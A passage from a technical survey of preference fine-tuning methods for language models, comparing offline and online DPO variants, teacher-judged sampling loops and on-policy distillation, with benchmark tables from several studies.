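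HyPO also partly relaxes the KL constraint. If the teacher's response is better by 3 units of reward, the optimum for this pair is $\delta=-50$ under the KL-regularised objective but +30 under HyPO, which takes the model much further from its reference.

Length creates another problem, because $\delta$ uses total log-probabilities. Suppose the model generated both responses in a pair, and the chosen one has 300 tokens and a log-probability of −120, while the rejected one has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −40. The pair counts as pessimistic although neither response is unusual for the model, and HyPO pushes until the long response is more likely than the short one. If the short response were the chosen one, HyPO would behave exactly like DPO. The loss therefore pushes harder on pairs that favour longer answers. Consistent with this, HyPO gave Mistral-7B-Instruct an AlpacaEval win rate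 16.5 points higher than DPO did before the correction for length, but only 3.8 points higher after it.

On the length-controlled win rate, HyPO beat DPO by 34.7% to 24.3% for a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and by 49.5% to 40.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Besides the new reference term, HyPO used a better reference model that had already been through preference training and a fixed extra margin in these results. Averaged over both models and both versions of the win rate, the full method beat DPO by 8.9 points, and the new reference term alone beat it by 4.7 points. In a direct comparison with identical settings, HyPO's answers won 55.9% of the time.

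These experiments all used UltraFeedback, where neither response comes from the target model. WPO improved on DPO with the same dataset by giving less weight to unlikely responses, so a better benchmark score doesn't establish that either explanation is right. Nobody seems to have tested HyPO on hybrid pairs with a single strong teacher, where the extra push would be largest.

### Trusting only what several models agree on

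A loss can also guard against over-optimisation, in which the training loss keeps improving while the responses get worse. Some methods have guarantees against it, including DPO with a supervised fine-tuning term and χ²PO, which uses a stronger penalty than the KL divergence. But these guarantees assume that the developer knows the distribution behind the data or has a model close to it, which is usually not true when the responses come from a proprietary teacher.

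Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, drop the assumption. Their method, PEPO, has three steps:

1. Split the preference data into $L$ equal parts.
2. Train a separate small set of added parameters on each part, with a DPO loss that has a slightly lower required margin.
3. When generating, give each response the lowest probability that any of the $L$ models gives it (after a correction that puts the models on a common scale), and renormalise.

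Suppose a response is absent from the data, and three models assign it probabilities of 0.67, 0.10 and 0.05. The first model has inflated the probability by accident, and taking the minimum, 0.05, removes the inflation. If all three models assign a response a high probability, the minimum is also high.

Applied to whole responses, the third step requires drawing samples from one model and rejecting most of those on which the others disagree. A cheaper version takes the minimum token by token. In Barla and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's levelled off with two or three models. At their best epochs, the three methods had these win rates against the starting model:

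| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO, token by token | 76.1 | 87.2 |
| χ²PO | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| DPO with a supervised fine-tuning term | 69.7 | 72.4 |

In theory, PEPO needs good coverage only of the responses a good model would give, whereas DPO needs good coverage of the responses of every model that training could produce. But the proof for PEPO treats each response as a separate item, and the data it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. That number is extremely large for language, so the experiments are better evidence for PEPO than the bound is.

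PEPO generates text more slowly because every token needs a pass through all $L$ models. Each model also learns from less data, and for the two 7-billion-parameter models the win rate fell again when $L$ was too large.

Teacher data poses a more basic limit because the theory assumes that both responses in a pair come from the same distribution and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Hybrid pairs with fixed roles satisfy neither condition. Splitting such a dataset puts the same teacher's style on the winning side of every part, so all the models learn the same shortcut, and taking the minimum does not remove it.

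## Sampling from the model and using the teacher as a judge

Every loss in the previous section works on existing responses, so a teacher's style stays in the data whatever weight the loss gives it. A developer can remove that style by having the target model write all the responses and using a teacher, reward model or automatic checker only to judge which ones are better.

Both responses in a pair then have the same author, so authorship can't predict the label. What does DPO learn instead? Suppose the developer samples $n$ responses and pairs the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. For a given response, let $u$ be the share of the model's own responses that the judge ranks below it. The response's probability of being the best of $n$ is proportional to $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,u^{n-1}$, and of being the worst to $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,(1-u)^{n-1}$, so

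$$\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}=(n-1)\log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

This log-ratio is the reward DPO ends up using if we treat the two responses as independent draws. The model's own probability cancels, so the reward depends only on the judge's ranking. With eight samples, a response that beats 90% of the others gets a reward of 15.4. In the hybrid pair, the teacher's response got a reward of 80 just because the teacher wrote it.

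### The training loop

Online and iterative DPO both repeat the same few steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample several responses to each from the *generator*, a copy of the target model.
2. Score the responses with the judge.
3. Pair the best response with the worst. If the answers can be checked, pair a random correct response with a random incorrect one, and skip the prompt if all the responses are correct or all are wrong.
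4. Update the target model with the DPO loss.
5. After every $s$ updates, copy the target model's weights into the generator, and if desired into the reference model.

With $s=1$, training is fully online. If the generator never gets new weights, training is offline, on the model's own responses. Iterative DPO lies in between and usually copies the weights only after a large set of prompts. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls training with shorter intervals, such as 5 to 100 updates, *semi-online*.

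Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed an early version of this method in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. As Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, the model wrote two responses to each prompt, an annotator picked the better one, and DPO then updated the model. The model sampled new pairs for every small batch, but the reference model stayed fixed.

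Iterative DPO usually replaces the reference model at the start of each round, which changes where training is heading. Each round multiplies the model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so if the judge's rewards stay the same, the ideal model after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Three rounds at $\beta=0.1$ therefore have the same ideal result as one round at $\beta=0.033$. In the running example, the ideal log-probability gap between the teacher's response and the model's own was −50 at $\beta=0.1$. It would be −20 after a second round and +10 after a third. The ideal model would then give the teacher's response the higher probability, but the loop trains only on responses it samples, and it has almost no chance of sampling this one.

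Replacing the reference model also removes the constraint that keeps the trained model close to its starting point, but keeping the reference fixed isn't always safer. On mathematics tasks, Lanchantin and colleagues found that online runs with a fixed reference model were more likely to collapse into very short answers.

### What resampling less often saves

A larger $s$ reduces waiting time, but the model still has to write the same number of responses. In fully online training, each update has to wait for its responses, and the generator can't start the next batch until that update is finished. With $s=100$, many machines can write the responses for the next 100 updates in parallel. To reduce the number of responses as well, a developer has to train on each one more than once.

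The drawback is that the responses become outdated between copies. The first update after a copy uses responses from the current model, and the last uses responses that are $s-1$ updates old, so the average age is $(s-1)/2$. That is 4.5 updates for $s=10$ and 49.5 for $s=100$. How much this matters depends on how much the model changes in that time. The model may no longer produce responses like an old rejected one, whereas a fresh sample would contain the mistakes it makes now.

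The whole loop takes considerably more GPU time than training on existing data. Tsai and colleagues ran three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts in 35 to 45 hours on four A100s, or 140 to 180 GPU-hours, including the time spent waiting for ratings. In each round, writing the responses took three to four hours, rating them about two and training six to eight. The three rounds also used about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o. A Zephyr run, which used ready-made responses from the same dataset, took 32 to 64 GPU-hours.

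### Early experiments with fresh samples

In 2024 it was still unclear whether sampling during training was worth this trouble. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) investigated when it matters in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They built artificial tasks in which the true reward depended only on a response's length. In one task, shorter was always better, so the reference model rarely wrote the best responses. In another, the best length was the average length in the data. Both tasks used a reward model learned from a fixed set of preferences.

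They varied the age of the data by changing how many responses the model wrote at a time, while keeping the number per update at 64. Older data slowed learning and gave a worse result when the best responses were rare, but made little difference when the best responses were common. The effect was largest in a third task, where most responses in the preference data were much shorter than the model's own. Pythia-1.4B also did better with fresher samples on ordinary chat prompts.

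Sampling cannot reach every unlikely response. A model can learn to write shorter responses gradually, because a slightly shorter response gets a slightly higher reward and the model soon samples one shorter still. But a proof that depends on one missing idea may get no reward until the model samples a response containing that idea.

Tajwar and colleagues also tested reusing each sample for several training steps. For a method that imitates the best of several responses, two steps worked better than one, but many more made the results worse. PPO, which limits the influence of outdated samples, did as well with eight steps as with one. On the tasks where good responses were rare, DPO on fresh samples learned faster than offline DPO and performed better by the end of training.

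In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) investigated why online training outperforms offline training. They relabelled the response pairs in four public datasets with an 11-billion-parameter preference model that stood in for human judgement. The offline runs trained directly on these pairs. The online runs used a smaller judge trained on the same pairs, so they had no extra information about human preferences. Both used the IPO loss and a 770-million-parameter model. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally gave better responses, and its best checkpoints were better on all four datasets.

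They then tested five possible explanations:

| Possible reason for the gap | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Save all the data from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on one dataset |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online model | Slightly better than the starting model |
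| Offline models are worse at ranking pairs | Compare ranking accuracy with the quality of the responses | Almost no relation |
| The loss compares two responses | Use a loss that doesn't | The gap remained |
| The models are too small | Use larger ones | The gap remained |

The shuffling test is the most informative because the two runs differed only in the order of the responses, which shows that when the model sees a response matters as well as what is in it. A small amount of shuffling didn't change the results, but heavier shuffling made them much worse.

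The second test resembles the situation of a developer with a strong teacher. The finished online model wrote much better responses than the starting model, and the most reliable judge available had labelled them, but offline training on them achieved very little. Data sampled close to the starting model did help. However, the online model wrote both responses in each of its pairs, so they may have differed little in quality. Geng and colleagues also got poor results from pairs of two strong responses.

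### Online and offline runs compared

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, scored by an automatic answer checker, and on chat prompts, scored by the reward model Athene-RM-8B. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two mathematics tests, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the score on Arena-Hard. GPT-4o judged both chat benchmarks. GRPO is group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method.

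| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | | |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s=5$ | | | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The offline runs used responses from the same starting model and the same judge as the other runs. No teacher wrote any of the responses, so authorship can't explain the gap between the runs. Sampling from the target model once, before training, removes the teacher's style, but the responses still become outdated as the model changes during training.

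In mathematics, copying new weights every 100 updates worked as well as copying them after every update. On chat prompts, $s=100$ was too unstable to use, at least with the settings chosen for that task. There were only 1,000 chat prompts, so one pass took 32 updates, and with $s=100$ the model would have made about three passes between copies. The whole run made about 47 passes, during which the offline responses grew increasingly out of date. This may explain why the gap on AlpacaEval was so large.

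Adding a supervised fine-tuning term for the chosen response, one of the anchors from the previous section, didn't help in mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues think this is because the chosen responses weren't losing much probability anyway. DPO runs also sometimes diverged suddenly, which was a bigger practical problem. Raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that limits updates when gradients are close to zero, made divergence less common.

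### Keeping the teacher's response in the pool

A developer can also have the teacher's own responses judged alongside the model's. Tsai and colleagues studied one such method, the practical version of *Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO). The ideal form of DNO, which takes its name from game theory, searches for a model whose responses would lose to any other model's at most half the time. The practical version is iterative DPO with a particular way of choosing pairs.

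In each round, a third of the prompts each received five responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and one from GPT-4o. GPT-4o then scored all six together from 0 to 6. Any response that scored at least 5 could be the chosen response in a pair, and any response at least two points lower could be the rejected one. A gap of one point was enough when Llama's response beat GPT-4o's, to compensate for GPT-4o's tendency to favour its own text. Each round also reused some of the pairs from earlier rounds.

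| At the start of | Target model's average score | GPT-4o's average score | Pairs where GPT-4o's response beat the model's | Pairs where the model's response beat GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 3.28 | 4.86 | 25,093 | 2,373 |
| Round 2 | 4.43 | 4.42 | 12,852 | 11,342 |
| Round 3 | 4.52 | 4.26 | 6,057 | 7,602 |

After one round of training, the target model's average score had risen from 3.28 to 4.43, almost the same as GPT-4o's. In pairs that compared the two models, GPT-4o's response was the chosen one 91% of the time in the first round but only 53% in the second. A rule that always chose the teacher's response would have reversed the label on 11,342 of the second round's pairs.

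The scores overstate the improvement somewhat. GPT-4o's responses didn't change during training, yet their average score fell by 0.44 points between the first two rounds. The second round's prompts may have been harder, or GPT-4o's answers may have looked worse next to stronger competing ones. The lower threshold also inflates the number of wins for the target model. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o again as the judge, the final model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one. This is consistent with equal quality, at least by GPT-4o's judgment.

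Ablations give some support for letting either side win. These are win rates against GPT-4o after three rounds:

| Rule for making pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either side can win | 43.9 | 41.8 | 5,324 |
| GPT-4o's response always chosen | 35.2 | 42.0 | 3,207 |
| GPT-4o's response chosen, but only if it scored higher | 38.0 | 38.6 | 4,802 |
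| No responses from GPT-4o | 37.0 | 40.9 | 2,648 |

The advantage of open roles shows mainly after the correction for length. On raw win rate, always choosing GPT-4o's response did just as well, and the model trained with open roles wrote the longest answers of the four. The comparison included only one run per rule. The study's main run, which used the same rule in a slightly different setup, had a raw win rate of 48.3%, so details of the setup can change the raw win rate by more than most of the differences between rules. The AIR experiments strengthen the case for open roles, since fixing the roles lowered scores by 6 to 13.5 points.

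The teacher's responses were most useful early on, when they were clearly better than the target model's. By the third round they won fewer comparisons than they lost. It would therefore make sense to collect new teacher responses only for prompts where the model still does badly, although Tsai and colleagues don't test this.

### How much of the gain comes from having a separate judge

Online training differs from ordinary offline DPO in using fresh samples and a separate model to judge them. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that much of the benefit comes from the judge. A judge trained on a dataset can't contain more information about preferences than the dataset does, but it may extract that information better than DPO, which has to express every preference through the probabilities of whole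 responses.

They compared the two kinds of preference model, a separate judge and a DPO model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using a larger reward model in place of people. Both started from the same fine-tuned Pythia model and were trained on the same pairs. The judge estimated more accurately how often one response would beat another, and it was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new responses.

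Their method, DP3O, brings the judge into offline training. The judge estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response really is the better one. DP3O mixes this estimate with the original label and trains towards the result:

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\big[q\log\sigma(m)+(1-q)\log\sigma(-m)\big],\qquad q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary DPO. Otherwise the gradient weight is $q-\sigma(m)$, which reaches zero at a finite margin. If the judge gives the chosen response a 73% chance of being better and $\alpha=0$, training stops widening the margin at 1, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening it.

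The table gives results for Pythia 2.8B. The win rate is an average over comparisons with the starting model's responses and with the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | Win rate | Training time in hours |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 2.67 |

DP3O closed half of the gap to iterative DPO without sampling any new responses. Zhang and colleagues call the two results comparable, which is generous given the half that remained. Softer labels alone don't explain the gain, because two methods that soften every label by the same amount did worse than DPO.

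Other experiments suggest that the judge generally isn't the main reason. In Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison, the offline runs used the same reward model or checker as the online ones and still did much worse. In Tang and colleagues' shuffling test, the separate judge labelled every pair, but offline training on those pairs rarely came close to the online result. A separate judge seems to help most when the alternative is a small set of noisy labels, as it was for Pythia.

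DP3O probably wouldn't make hybrid pairs with fixed roles work, either. A judge trained on pairs that always favour the teacher would learn to recognise the teacher's text, give it a probability close to 1 and pass the same shortcut on to the target model.

### When training exploits the judge

A model trained offline can learn a judge's mistakes only from the pairs in the dataset, whereas a model trained online keeps generating new text, and whatever the judge overrates becomes more common in the next batch. Tang and colleagues measured one part of this problem and found that the judge agreed less often with the larger preference model as the target model moved away from the judge's training data.

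Zhang and colleagues tested an extreme case by flipping some of the labels before training. With 30% flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, offline DPO scored 37.6% and iterative DPO 11.3%. The offline model was still about as good as the starting model, winning 52% of comparisons with it, but the iterative model won 17%. Random judging errors would tend to cancel out over many pairs, so the judge must have consistently preferred some kinds of bad response for the model to get this much worse. Each round also selected the most extreme examples from eight samples.

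A good judge can also reward too narrow a set of qualities. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model on chat prompts alone, its AlpacaEval win rate nearly doubled to 62.8%, well above the 43.5% of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But its MATH500 score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Its answers also kept getting longer, because the reward model favoured length. The team partially remedied this by correcting the reward for length when choosing a checkpoint.

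Training on mathematics and chat together avoided the loss. That model scored 57.3% on MATH500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval, about as good as or better than the specialised models on each. Including prompts whose answers a program can check gives training a reward that is hard to game. A developer should also evaluate with a different judge from the one used in training. In the DNO study, GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge in training, the opponent and the final judge, so some of the measured gain may only be a closer resemblance to GPT-4o. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct replaced GPT-4o as the judge in training, the model kept 62% of the gain in its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o.

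### What sampling can't reach

The loop can't reward an answer that the model never gives. In the mathematics runs, Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip about half of the prompts in each batch because the responses to each of those prompts were either all correct or all wrong.

The problem may grow during training. In all the mathematics runs that used new samples from the updated model, the entropy of its next-token predictions fell sharply, so the samples became less varied. Adding a term to the loss to keep entropy up didn't reliably prevent this. Entropy fell less on chat prompts, where rewards vary by degree instead of being right or wrong.

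When every sample for a prompt fails, a developer still needs text from outside the model, as a warm start, an opening for the model to continue, or a competing response in the pool. Drawing more samples helps only if the model has a realistic chance of success. In the DNO ablations, raising the number of samples per prompt from one to seven changed the length-controlled win rate by no more than 2.1 points, with no clear trend.

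### Letting the teacher score every token

In *on-policy distillation*, the target model also writes the responses, but the teacher scores each token instead of ranking whole responses. The teacher reads the response and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token at that point. If $T$ is the teacher's distribution, the score for token $y_t$ is

$$a_t=\log\frac{T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

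Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive score and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative score. Scoring each token gives far more detailed feedback than one label per pair. But unlike labelling pairs, it needs the teacher's token probabilities, which rules out most proprietary teachers.

A large mismatch between the teacher and the target model still causes problems when the target model writes the responses itself. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured mismatch by how much the two models' lists of most likely tokens overlapped on the target model's responses. They trained the target model in each of two pairs, one closely matched and one badly matched, and averaged accuracy over nine mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 37.1% to 45.7% in the closely matched pair. In the badly matched pair it stayed at 6.9%, and responses grew to an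 average of 22,395 tokens, with about two thirds lacking a final answer in the required format.

Part of the cause is that the model rarely samples the tokens it most needs to learn. A token contributes to training only when the model samples it, so its average upward push is $\pi_\theta\log(T/\pi_\theta)$, which shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for the token does. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5, the push is 0.16 when the model gives it 0.1, but only 0.006 at 0.001 and 0.0001 at 0.00001.

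The target model increasingly got stuck repeating a phrase, which made the problem worse because a teacher that has read the same phrase many times also predicts that it will continue. After sixteen repetitions, the KL divergence between the two models had fallen by a factor of 63, so the scores contained almost no correction even though the response had plainly failed.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, TIDE, limits the size of the negative scores and trains directly on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens at the positions where the target model most underweights them. With the badly matched teacher, TIDE raised accuracy to 20.3% and cut the average length to 7,294 tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a teacher reached 16.3%, which was better than using the badly matched teacher without TIDE. The target model in this pair was a base model with no chat training, which may account for some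 of its difficulty finishing answers.
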